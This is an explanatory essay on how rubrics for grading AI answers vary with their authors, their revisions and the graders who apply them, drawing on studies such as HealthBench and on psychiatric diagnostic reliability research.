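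Nearly every model-written item that a correct report failed covered something the task did not require. For the payroll files, one item was whether the report recommended turning off public access, and another was about missing resource locks, a minor safeguard. A report that identified both planted problems and stopped there failed. Only 21% of correct reports passed even when graded on just the four items that Opus ranked as most important.

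The comparison does not show that people write better rubrics than models. The researcher who wrote the items knew which problems were planted and what a correct report needed to contain. Opus had the inventory and an instruction that incomplete reports should fail, but had to guess what counted as complete. A security team that wants every report to recommend a fix might prefer the rubric Opus wrote. The hand-written rubric also missed omissions. When the researchers added another real weakness to each inventory, it passed all 12 reports that didn't mention the new weakness.

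The graders were lenient when asked for only an overall verdict, without a rubric. All three passed every correct report, and Sonnet also passed every report that missed a planted problem. With a vague rubric that required top marks on three broad qualities, results again depended on the grader. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

The aggregation rule also affected the pass rate. A shorter rubric by Opus, with about eight items per system, passed 5.6% of correct reports in a larger set of 108. When the researchers allowed one failed item per report, that rose to 69.4%, with no change to any item or verdict. A looser rule can also pass bad reports, since a report with a serious fault may fail only one item.

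Developers could easily overlook how strict this shorter rubric was if they tested it mostly on faulty reports. It caught 98.6% of faulty reports, so on a test set in which 90% of the reports were faulty, its verdicts would be 89% accurate. On a set with equal numbers of good and faulty reports, the accuracy would be 52%, about the same as a coin toss. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately how many good outputs pass and how many bad ones fail.

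### The same effect on human-labeled answers

The team checked the result against human judgment using RAGTruth, a public collection of AI answers and summaries in which annotators marked claims the source text did not support. Opus wrote ten general items about faithfulness and ranked them by importance.

| What the grader used | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
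| One overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Top 3 items | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Top 6 items | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 items | 41.2% | 95.0% |

About half of the faithful answers to questions failed an item that forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supported. One of the failed answers said that the software company Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down from the post. The source passages described the founder's departure and the appointment of two successors, and the annotators accepted the small inference connecting these events.

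The format had more influence here. When the same ten items were written as a single paragraph, the grader passed 75% of faithful responses, presumably because it no longer had to fail a response for one doubtful point. On SummEdits, a set of summaries that people had labeled for consistency with a conversation, using ten items lowered the share of good summaries that passed from 91% to 77%.

The largest differences in the study come from synthetic reports under an all-must-pass rule. The tests on human labels compared a model's rubric with an overall verdict, so they are weaker evidence of how much two rubric authors differ. All the graders and model authors were Claude models.

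Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, also found that the grader mattered little. Six configurations of models from two companies graded one another's answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders for 0.2%. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, the graders agreed as well as before, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89. Removing the official answer too lowered the correlation to 0.63 and raised scores. For exam questions, the official answer seems to set most of the standard.

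Some graders do not follow a rubric so closely, which limits how far its author can set the standard. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of HealthBench items and left the answers unchanged, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model had written the reversed items, so some may have been faulty, but that seems unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

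### When a model revises its own rubric

A developer unhappy with a rubric may ask a model to look for gaps and ambiguities in it. Asgari and colleagues tried this for four rounds on the hand-written security rubric, without showing the model any labeled reports. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

| Reviser | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, first run | 97% | 6% |
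| Opus, second run | 97% | 11% |
| Haiku | 97% | 6% |
| Sonnet | 97% | 64% |
| Opus, with the number of items fixed | 97% | 72% |
| Opus, allowed only to delete or merge items | 97% | 100% |

The models revised the criteria toward their own idea of a good report, mostly by adding requirements for advice on fixing the problems. Across the 12 systems, the number of such items rose from 1 to 13 in both unrestricted Opus runs.

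In another attempt, the model tested its rubric on sample reports it had written. It stated what verdict each should receive and revised the rubric whenever the grader disagreed. The grader's verdicts matched the model's on 71 or 72 of the 72 samples in every round, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports. The model had written the samples to the same standard as the rubric items, so the agreement didn't show whether that standard was the one the researchers wanted.

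Labeled examples worked much better. Opus revised its rubric once, using 36 reports from four systems, each marked pass or fail. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 6% to more than 80%. The revised rubric made advice on fixes optional and added a broad item on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. With this item, the rubric caught all 12 reports that omitted the additional weakness.

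Further revision without labels undid the improvement. Opus deleted the broad item in nearly every system, once calling it "the vague completeness check", and the share of those omissions caught fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another. On RAGTruth, labeled examples had raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 43% to 71%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46%.

To find out what each item contributed, the team used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. Suppose that n items fail a report. If someone added the rubric's items one at a time in random order, the report would fail as soon as the first of those n appeared. Each is equally likely to come first, so each receives a share of

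1 / n

and all other items receive nothing. For a faulty report the share is credit, and for a correct report it is blame. An item has a unique catch when it is the only one to fail a faulty report, because deleting it would let that report pass.

Across the security rubrics, the revising models deleted 186 items. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 carried any blame, so the models removed many useful items and almost no harmful ones.

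Asgari and colleagues propose a gate that checks each change before it enters the rubric. The gate blocks deleting any item that catches an error no other item catches, and adding any item that fails a report labeled correct. It also freezes items that came from people or from labeled examples. In the security tests, the gate kept nine of ten revised rubrics within five points of their original quality. In the tenth, it accepted a rewritten item as if it were new. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half the loss, partly because the lessons learned from the labels were in clauses within longer items.

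The freeze is necessary because labeled examples may be scarce. An item that checks for a rare fault shows no benefit if no labeled report contains that fault. The gate can only preserve the standard in the labels and frozen items, so someone still has to decide whether that standard is the overseer's.

### Two clinicians and a model

Experts with the same training also write different rubrics for the same case. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied 823 cases, mostly segments of real medical visits. An AI system called Hyperscribe had turned recordings of the visits into notes for the patient's chart. For each case, two clinicians independently chose the best and worst of several notes and each wrote a rubric, and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third.

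The researchers accepted a clinician's rubric only if, in all three runs, an AI grader scored the clinician's favorite note above the one they had rejected. Each accepted rubric therefore reflected at least this part of the clinician's judgment. The grader then used all three rubrics to score ten notes per case from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe.

Kendall's tau measures how similarly two rubrics rank the notes:

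τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ten notes form 45 pairs, so if two rubrics put 35 pairs in the same order and 10 in opposite orders, tau is 25/45, or 0.56. The study's median values were in the following ranges.

| Authors of the two rubrics | Versions 1 to 4 | Versions 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
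| Two clinicians | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.43 |
| A clinician and o3 | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

Even at the upper end of agreement, two clinicians' rubrics ordered more than a fifth of the pairs differently, excluding ties. The grader caused little of this disagreement, because its repeated scores with the same clinician's rubric usually matched exactly. The true differences between clinicians may be larger, because every rubric had to include an item on completeness and one on not repeating the chart, and clinicians could start from a ready-made draft.

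Shah and colleagues attribute the narrowing gap partly to better notes, which are harder to rank, and partly to improvement in the model's rubrics. The second explanation is doubtful, because o3 wrote one rubric per case and the researchers used it unchanged for all seven versions. The later notes may have differed in ways that o3's items happened to cover. The company that makes Hyperscribe funded the clinicians' work and employed several of the researchers. It has an interest in the finding that a rubric costing 2 cents ranks notes about as well as one costing $29.50.

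Experts agree much more readily when they review somebody else's list. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of AI answers in law and finance, independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the items that other experts had written. But reviewers can accept an item as reasonable without considering it one of the most important, and they may not notice what is missing. In the security study, a reviewer would probably also have found each item requiring a recommended fix sensible.

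### Criteria that change during grading

A single author can also change standards partway through grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and asks the user to mark sample outputs as good or bad. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they learned what their criteria should be by grading. They refined their lists and sometimes went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers called this criteria drift and concluded that nobody can settle the criteria completely before seeing outputs.

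Criteria sometimes drift because the person writing them learns from the answers. Whoever wrote the fever rubric might not think of aspirin until an answer recommends it. Adding an item about aspirin then brings the rubric closer to what the children's doctor wanted all along, and the rubric writer should regrade the earlier answers.

Drift can also be a mistake. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts who had already written criteria tended to add items about formatting and readability after seeing a model's outputs. The researchers asked whether these were real improvements or reactions to the particular outputs. If the best fever answer in a small sample uses a numbered list, a rubric writer may start to require numbered lists. One way to check is to test the revised rubric on new answers that the overseer has judged separately. If a new item reflects the overseer's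 standard and not just the sample, it should bring the rubric's grades closer to those judgments.

Standards can also change while the criteria stay the same. A grader who has just read fifty excellent answers may grade the next one more harshly. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated the same control idea in two waves of the study so that the researchers could correct for such changes. If a participant's rating of the control fell by one point, the researchers added a point to that person's later ratings of AI-written ideas. Rubric users could make a similar correction by regrading a few saved answers at intervals.

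The model revisers in the security study had only the inventory, the current items and their own preferences to work from. Their changes may have been so one-sided because they had no outputs to learn from.

### When different items pick out the same cases

A defender of rubrics could point out that different lists of criteria sometimes give the same verdicts. After one revision of the criteria for an anxiety disorder, much the same patients still met the criteria. A Swedish study described in *An evaluation of variation in published estimates of schizophrenia prevalence from 1990─2013* found a schizophrenia prevalence of 0.40% under DSM-III, 0.42% under its 1987 revision and 0.43% under DSM-IV.

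Sets of diagnostic criteria with a shared origin are more likely to agree, but they don't always. Medina, Escamilla and colleagues reviewed 129 patients in a genetic study in Costa Rica. Diagnoses under the 1987 revision of DSM-III hardly differed from those under DSM-IV, but they differed greatly from those under the Research Diagnostic Criteria.

When an answer must meet every item to pass, adding an item changes the verdict only on answers that meet all the others and fail the new one. Almost every correct security report lacked a recommended fix, so requiring one changed nearly all the verdicts. When a diagnosis requires, say, five of eight symptoms, replacing one symptom can change the diagnosis only for patients close to the cutoff. Two lists of criteria should therefore agree when the same cases tend to meet the items on both and few cases are borderline. They should disagree when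 one list requires something that many otherwise acceptable cases lack, such as a long illness or the absence of depression.

Some evidence suggests that definitions overlap in this way. Peralta and Cuesta, in *The underlying structure of diagnostic systems of schizophrenia*, applied 23 definitions to 660 patients with psychotic symptoms and found that three underlying factors explained 58% of the variation. Many of the definitions must therefore have been measuring related things, though the three factors left 42% of the variation unexplained.

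Agreement also depends on whether the user needs a verdict on one answer or a comparison over many. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had the same model write three rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks from the same instructions. A grader used them to score proposed code changes from 0 to 1. A change's score differed by an average of about 0.11 between rubrics. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric, and tau fell from 0.96 to between 0.73 and 0.75.

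Yet the three sets of rubrics were about equally good at separating working code from failing code. On average across tasks, the chance that a working change outscored a failing one was between 0.82 and 0.84 for each set. A developer comparing coding systems over many tasks could use any of the three, but would have less reason to trust a small difference in score between two changes on one task.

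Averaging helps only with differences that vary from task to task. One author wrote all three sets of programming rubrics, so they shared any preference that author had. Opus's criteria included recommended fixes for one security system after another, and grading more reports with its rubric would have repeated the error. In the 1960s, psychiatrists in Brooklyn and in Britain each diagnosed a long series of admissions, but the totals still differed, with 163 cases of schizophrenia in one series and 85 in the other.

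## The judgment left in applying each item

Once a rubric author has written the list, a grader still has to decide whether each item fits the answer. The decision is easy when an answer ignores an item or repeats it almost word for word, but many answers fall in between.

### A late and hedged warning

Item A of the fever rubric, worth 5 points, requires an answer to say clearly that a baby under three months needs urgent care. Suppose the parent mentions only a "young baby", and the model writes four paragraphs about thermometers, fluids and light clothing, then ends with "Fevers in newborns can occasionally be serious, so you may want to have a doctor take a look fairly soon."

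To mark item A, the grader has to make four decisions.

1. Does the sentence say what the item requires? "Newborns" usually means babies in their first month, and the item covers the first three. "Fairly soon" could mean tonight or later in the week.
2. If it does, is it clear enough? The warning comes last, after a long passage that treats the fever as something to manage at home, and the words "occasionally" and "may want to" soften it.
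3. Does the context excuse what is missing? If the parent had said that the baby was ten months old, most graders would probably forgive an answer with no warning at all. If the answer had begun by asking the baby's age, some would let the warning wait for the reply, and others would object that the parent might never reply.
4. What happens to a partial match? The answer conveys that a fever can be serious in a very young baby, but not how quickly to act. The item allows only 5 points or none.

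The grader's instructions can settle some of this in advance. *M⋆* (2026), a paper about memory for AI agents, includes grading rules that follow HealthBench's official method. Under these rules, an answer must meet every requirement in an item, though it need not include every example introduced with "such as". A grader who thinks that "fairly soon" is not urgent must therefore fail item A, however good the rest of the sentence is. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a fuller prompt, with a warning not to mark a negative item as met just because the answer is good.

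The default prompt in *Autorubric*, by contrast, tells the grader that an answer can satisfy an item implicitly, through context or tone. A grader following that prompt has more reason to accept "newborns" and "a doctor". With the same rubric, the same answer could earn 5 points under one set of instructions and nothing under another.

Graders often seem to have trouble with answers that only partly meet an item. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three AI graders with experts on 100 samples. When the experts said an item was not met, the AI graders agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were stricter than the experts overall. The paper's explanation is that people and models probably treated partly met items differently.

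Graders still face borderline decisions when they can award partial credit. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a person and an AI grader scored the same answers from 0 to 3, and they differed mainly over whether a partly correct answer deserved 1 or 2. They agreed 82% of the time on the simpler question of whether an answer was correct. A four-point scale has three boundaries instead of the one in a yes-or-no item, so it creates more borderline decisions, though each affects the score less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) defends yes-or-no verdicts on similar grounds, arguing that a graded scale needs extra design and more subjective calibration.

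### "Marked", "excessive" and "clinically significant"

Psychiatric criteria contain many words like "clearly". In DSM-5, a patient with depression may have "markedly" less interest in activities, and a patient with generalized anxiety disorder must have "excessive" worry. Many disorders also require "clinically significant" distress or impairment, and clinicians must make a different comparison to apply each of these terms.

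| Word in the criteria | What the clinician compares | Similar wording in a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | The strength of the sign with an unstated cutoff | "Clearly" tells the parent to get help |
| Excessive | The sign with what the circumstances justify | Gives "unnecessarily" alarming advice |
| Clinically significant | The consequences with what would concern a clinician | Omits "medically important" information |

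Two clinicians can rank ten patients identically by loss of interest and still disagree about where "marked" begins. Judging whether worry is "excessive" requires facts about the patient's circumstances, because constant worry about money may be excessive in someone with savings but not in someone facing eviction. "Clinically significant" leaves the clinician much of the decision the criteria were supposed to settle. *Diagnosing comorbidity in psychiatric hospital*, which covers 250 first admissions, warns that interviewers who screen for every symptom may give weight to "yes" answers about problems that are not clinically significant.

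Technical terms can hide the same difficulty. Anhedonia is roughly an inability to feel pleasure, and psychologists have written several scales to measure it. Montero-Espinoza (2025), in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, shows that a person could have anhedonia according to one scale but not another. The developers of one pair of scales tried to exclude the kind of anhedonia they associated with depression. Two clinicians applying an item called "anhedonia" can therefore be looking for different things.

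*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have more than one meaning, from vague terms, which have a clear meaning but a fuzzy boundary. Item A contains both kinds. "Urgent care" is ambiguous because in the United States it can mean immediate treatment or a walk-in clinic for minor illnesses, and a better item would name the emergency department. "Clearly" is vague, and rewording can only move its boundary. If the item required advice to go "within the hour", graders would still have to decide whether "as soon as you can" meets it.

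In the co-scientist study, each AI grader agreed with the majority of experts 78% to 84% of the time about which of two research plans better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time about which plan was clearer to execute. Random guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

### Symptoms in context

Some psychiatrists think that better wording cannot solve the problem, because no one can recognize a symptom in isolation. *The psychiatric interview* (Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas, 2012) contrasts psychiatric criteria with strict operational definitions, which name a procedure that settles whether a term applies. For example, a thermometer helps to settle whether water has frozen. No comparable procedure identifies a "bizarre delusion" or an unstable sense of self, so the clinician has to recognize a pattern.

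They argue that mental symptoms can't be identified in isolation. A doctor can examine a swollen ankle without knowing much about the patient's life, but a mood or a strange thought is part of a continuous stream of experience, and its connections to the rest of that stream make it one symptom rather than another. A smile, for example, is silly only in relation to what the person is talking about. Everyday language adds to the difficulty, because patients who say they feel depressed may mean that they are irritable, exhausted or anxious, or even that they hear unpleasant voices. On this view, when a patient answers "yes" to a question about depression, the interviewer should ask further questions to find out what the patient means.

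Nordgaard and her co-authors illustrate this with a 27-year-old man who was interviewed twice. One interview was fully structured. The other was conversational, with the interviewer following his story and asking for details and examples.

| Structured interview | Conversational interview |
|---|---|
| Thoughts of death and suicide | Suicidal thoughts, and thoughts of stabbing his mother "just to see what would happen", which feel alien to him |
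| Insomnia and lack of energy | Sleeps by day, and paints, reads and plays computer games at night |
| Difficulty concentrating | Some difficulty, but none while painting or gaming, and he hears his thoughts aloud |
| No delusions | Feels that someone else's thoughts enter his head |

The structured interview led to a diagnosis of major depression, while the conversation suggested a disorder related to schizophrenia. In another pair of transcripts, a patient denied ever having had thoughts put into his head, but in conversation he described thoughts that ran out of control and, after several follow-up questions, said that God sent him some of them. A skeptic could say the interviewer suggested this by asking whether the thoughts felt alien. To avoid leading patients in this way, Nordgaard and her co-authors accept an answer only if the patient gives an example or puts the idea in their own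 words.

They would keep lists. They reject free-form interviews as unreliable, and their conversational interviewer must still collect enough information to score every item afterwards. They object to treating a bare "yes" or "no" as the score. Even fixed questions leave interviewers some discretion, because they choose which part of a reply to pursue, as *‘Is it in your basic personality?’* points out.

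### Structured interviews and expert consensus

Nordgaard, Parnas and two colleagues tested the criticism in *Assessing the diagnostic validity of a structured psychiatric interview* (2012). A trained non-clinician interviewed 100 patients on their first admission to a psychiatric hospital, using the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-IV (SCID). Two experienced clinicians then agreed on a diagnosis for each patient from videotaped conversational interviews and other evidence. Kappa between the two methods was 0.18. The structured interview identified 19% of the patients the clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia and gave that diagnosis to no one else.

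Kvig and Nilssen (2023), in *Does method matter?*, repeated the comparison with 55 patients in northern Norway and found a kappa of 0.21. A team of experts diagnosed schizophrenia in 35 of the patients. A social worker using the SCID diagnosed it in 16 of those 35 and in one other patient. Of the 19 whom the SCID missed, seven had a deferred diagnosis, meaning that the interview had not produced one.

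The two methods in these comparisons differed in several ways. The Norwegian social worker had no training in psychopathology and spent about an hour and a half with each patient. The experts drew on several conversations, medical records, relatives' accounts and the observations of ward staff. Some patients also hide their symptoms. In an earlier study of first admissions for psychosis, which Kvig and Nilssen cite, 13.7% of patients denied all their psychotic symptoms and another 33.3% revealed only some. Other comparisons of structured interviews with expert diagnoses found kappas from 0.59 to 0.90, and Kvig and Nilssen attribute much of that variation to the sources each method could use. Differences in the available information may therefore explain more of the poor agreement than the checklist does. The expert consensus was also based on clinicians' judgment and was not checked against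 what later happened to the patients.

Defenders of structured interviews argue that diagnosis is unreliable without them. According to *Implementing the semi-structured interview Kiddie-SADS-PL into an in-patient adolescent clinical setting*, clinicians from the same profession and workplace often disagreed about a patient even when they had the same information. Researchers developed structured interviews in response. The newer SCID-5 has a good record of agreement between raters. According to *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder*, two raters at a joint interview agreed more than 75% of the time that a disorder was present, for every diagnosis but one. When a second rater repeated the interview, kappa was at least 0.75 for major depression, bipolar disorder and psychotic disorders.

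That reply does not answer the critics' complaint about validity, because two interviewers who both accept a patient's false denial of delusions will agree perfectly. The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because Kvig and Nilssen do not report how often a second team of experts would have reached the same consensus.

Only part of the critics' argument applies to rubrics. An AI answer is a finished text, so a grader has no hidden experience to draw out, and follow-up questions would not change what the parent read. But the meaning of a sentence still depends on its context. "Have a doctor take a look fairly soon" sounds routine after four paragraphs of home care, but would sound urgent after "this can't wait until morning". A grader who only checks whether the answer mentions a doctor would miss the difference.

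### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

Physicians disagree fairly often about whether an answer meets a HealthBench item, even though they all see the same conversation, answer and item. OpenAI released 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians for checking AI graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) grouped these verdicts into 29,511 cases, each with one item applied to one answer, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. All the cases used the 34 items of HealthBench Consensus, which describe behaviors that physicians had strongly agreed were important. Physicians still disagreed about whether particular answers showed those behaviors.

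OpenAI's analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, about the same as between physicians and its AI grader, GPT-4.1. Those figures are probably not the simple share of matching verdicts, because physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases. They are closer to the macro F1 between physicians, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across topics. GPT-4.1's was 0.709. Much of the 77.5% could be due to chance, because physicians marked 77% of verdicts as "met", and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

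Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of the variation by fitting a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the item and the physician. The residual is the variation that neither explains.

| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| Items, because answers meet some more often than others | 15.8% |
| Physicians, because some are consistently more lenient | 2.4% |
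| Residual | 81.8% |

Lenient and strict physicians were evidently not the main cause of disagreement. Removing the votes of seven physicians whose grading was unusual changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The item share also has little to do with disagreement, because an item can be hard to meet but easy to judge. In a separate analysis, the choice of item explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

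The residual needs careful reading, because not all of it is disagreement. The model includes no term for the individual case, so the residual also contains ordinary differences between answers that everyone can see. A rough calculation separates the two. When pairs of physicians disagree at a rate *d*, the variance of verdicts within a case is

d / 2

With *d* at about 0.22, that is 0.11. Consistent leniency accounts for 0.004 of this, leaving about 0.106. The full residual is 0.148, so more than a quarter of it comes from answers that physicians tend to agree on.

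The other part mixes two kinds of disagreement. One arises when an answer is ambiguous under a particular item, as the "fairly soon" sentence is under item A. Physicians with different views of "clearly" would then give different verdicts each time. The other is chance, since a tired physician may skip the last sentence today and notice it tomorrow. To separate the two, the same physicians would have to grade the same cases again, and nobody asked them to. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reviewing the same slides a second time repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Chance could therefore account for much of the residual.

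More graders per case would help as well. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two, so a disagreement was a tie with no majority. If a share *p* of all physicians would mark a case as met, two of them disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

If, on each case, 87% of physicians would give the same verdict, pairs would disagree about 22.6% of the time. If physicians were instead evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, pairs would disagree on half of the divided cases, or 22.5% overall. Researchers with only two verdicts per case cannot tell these situations apart. Averaging more verdicts would largely solve the problem in the first situation, but the second would need better items or a decision from the overseer.

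### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Physicians had labeled 711 of the conversations, and their labels are the most useful clue to the causes of disagreement. In some conversations the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, while in others medicine had no settled answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases in dispute |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
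| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

The odds of a dispute were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or phrasing was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Each item is about the answer, so two physicians who do not know the best treatment can still agree that an answer admitted the uncertainty. But when a parent leaves out the baby's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a ten-month-old, and they will expect different advice.

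The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and conversations with missing context may also have had harder items to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas note that a label for a whole conversation is too coarse, because missing information may matter for one item but not another.

They also looked at evaluative wording. Three AI models classified the criteria within the items, and by majority vote about 70% of the criteria called for a judgment about what an answer ought to do. Items with more of this wording produced somewhat more disagreement, but the wording explained only 1.2% of the variation. This should not reassure rubric authors much, because the study had only 34 items and most were evaluative, which left little to compare. Also, a word such as "clearly" causes no dispute when an answer opens with "go to the emergency department now", only when the answer is hedged,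 and the analysis counts that disagreement as residual variation instead of attributing it to the wording.

Physicians disagreed more often on borderline answers. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. Some of this pattern is automatic, because the same verdicts determine both the pass rate and the disagreement. An analysis that reduced this overlap still found a small effect.

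### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Psychiatrists disagreed even more when they graded AI answers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented mental health messages. The rubric covered eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm, and described every point on a five-point scale. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing on examples, the intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities.

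The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerned how well the answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 of the answers a 4, including 163 that the first rated 2. Interviews revealed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a high rating only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

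The two had answered the first question about item A, what counts as saying it, differently. Each applied a private rule to the same item, so their disagreement was criterion variance that the rubric had not removed. A yes-or-no item asking whether the answer states that it comes from an AI would probably have made their verdicts agree. The rubric author and the overseer would still have to decide whether a good answer needs such a statement.

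Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed about values, and that an average of their ratings may represent nobody's view. For boundaries, a 2 and a 4 average to a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought the answer deserved. The evidence is weaker for the other qualities. Only three psychiatrists rated the answers, and each rated every answer once, so nobody knows how consistently they would have rated the same answer twice. The deviation between their ratings averaged about half a point. It was somewhat larger for answers about suicidal thoughts (0.60), where the stakes are highest, than for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.46).

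The psychiatrists also did not keep all the items separate. Their ratings of the severity and likelihood of potential harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that an overall sense of danger determined both. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), overall judgments were likewise more consistent than the items behind them. Fifty participants and an AI grader gave conversations overall scores that had a correlation of 0.84. When they selected the behaviors they had observed from a list, the grader's F1 against the human majority was 0.69 for good behaviors but only 0.11 for problematic ones.

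### Answers close to a pass mark

Small differences in strictness matter most for an answer near a cutoff. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases, each graded on 30 yes-or-no items. To set a minimum, the researchers had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The answers met an average of 10.2 items, or 34%, so the researchers made 10 the lowest number that earns any credit.

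The median physician answer met nine items and would therefore have scored zero. It would have reached the threshold if the grader had accepted one more hedged or implied statement. The items reward explicit statements, and a busy physician may leave obvious things unsaid, so the physicians' low scores don't necessarily mean their advice was poor, as with HealthBench. Zheng and colleagues had also removed cases on which AI models met more than half the items, so the remaining rubrics were hard to satisfy.

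They used two AI graders, GPT-5.1 and a small model they had trained on physicians' verdicts. GPT-5.1 marked items as met less readily, and they chose it for the main results partly because its strictness gives a conservative estimate. That is reasonable for a benchmark, as long as users remember that an answer's score near the cutoff depends on the choice of grader. A hospital that wanted scores to match its own physicians' reading of the items might prefer the small model.

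### Repairs to items and to grading

Rubric authors can reduce some of this judgment by adding examples. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which graded examples helped GPT-4 rate short essays by second-language writers. The best examples for item A would be close to the boundary, such as the "fairly soon" sentence, marked as not met. The overseer, or someone who knows its view, has to supply the verdicts for these examples. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) finds that clarifying a rubric without human labels made AI graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

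More detailed instructions do not always improve grading. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* compared five ways of instructing an AI grader, including a single rubric, a list of items and a separate judgment for each criterion, and concluded that simpler instructions were better.

In one psychiatric study that Kvig and Nilssen describe, trained nurses who conducted structured interviews made significantly better diagnoses when they could also use medical records. The HealthBench findings suggest that supplying missing facts would also reduce disputes over AI answers, but this remains untested. Adding facts could also change what the test measures. If the parent's message gave the baby's age, graders would know what advice to expect, but the test could no longer show whether the model asks for it. The rubric author could instead put the condition in the item, by requiring the warning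 whenever the parent has not given the age.

Another repair is to grade each item in a separate call to the model. A grader that sees the whole rubric may let one verdict influence another. After marking B and C as met, for example, it might give A the benefit of the doubt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and defines an ideal grader as one for which

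M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

Here M(c, R)[r] is the verdict on item r when grader M applies rubric R to conversation c, and R′ is any other rubric that contains r. Developers can check whether other items affect a verdict by grading an item alone and then with the rest of its rubric. Grading each item in a separate call, as HealthBench does, prevents this influence, but the grader still has to decide what a word like "clearly" means in an item.

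Graders can also support each verdict with a quotation. In the study of 250 first admissions, an expert who worked from written material followed a similar rule, counting a symptom only if the notes described the patient's behavior or quoted the patient. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds this into an AI grading system called RULERS, which turns a rubric into a checklist and uses the same checklist for every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text where possible. The system then uses 200 human-scored examples to adjust the results to the human scale.

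Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. On student essays graded by GPT-4o, RULERS reached 0.71, compared with 0.44 when they only asked the model for a score. On summaries graded by a small Llama model, RULERS scored lower than a competing checklist method, 0.21 to 0.26. RULERS had an advantage in the main comparison because only its scores were adjusted to human scores, but Hong and colleagues report that further tests ruled out the adjustment as the sole cause of the gains.

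A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the answer, but not that the quotation satisfies the item. Two graders who disagree about the fever answer would both quote its last sentence. They would at least see from the quotations that they disagree about "fairly soon", and the rubric author could then decide whether that phrase satisfies the item.

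## What an agreement figure does and does not show

Two clinicians using the same criteria for depression can agree well in one study and poorly in another. Sometimes this is because the patients differ, but often it is because the clinicians had a harder task in one of the studies.

### Joint rating and test-retest

In some reliability studies of the 1970s, a second clinician rated the first one's interview, a design called joint rating. In others, called test-retest studies, each clinician conducted a separate interview. Joint rating, which can also use a recording, mainly measures whether two people interpret the same evidence alike. Test-retest comes closer to showing whether another clinic would have given the same diagnosis, which is what a patient would want to know.

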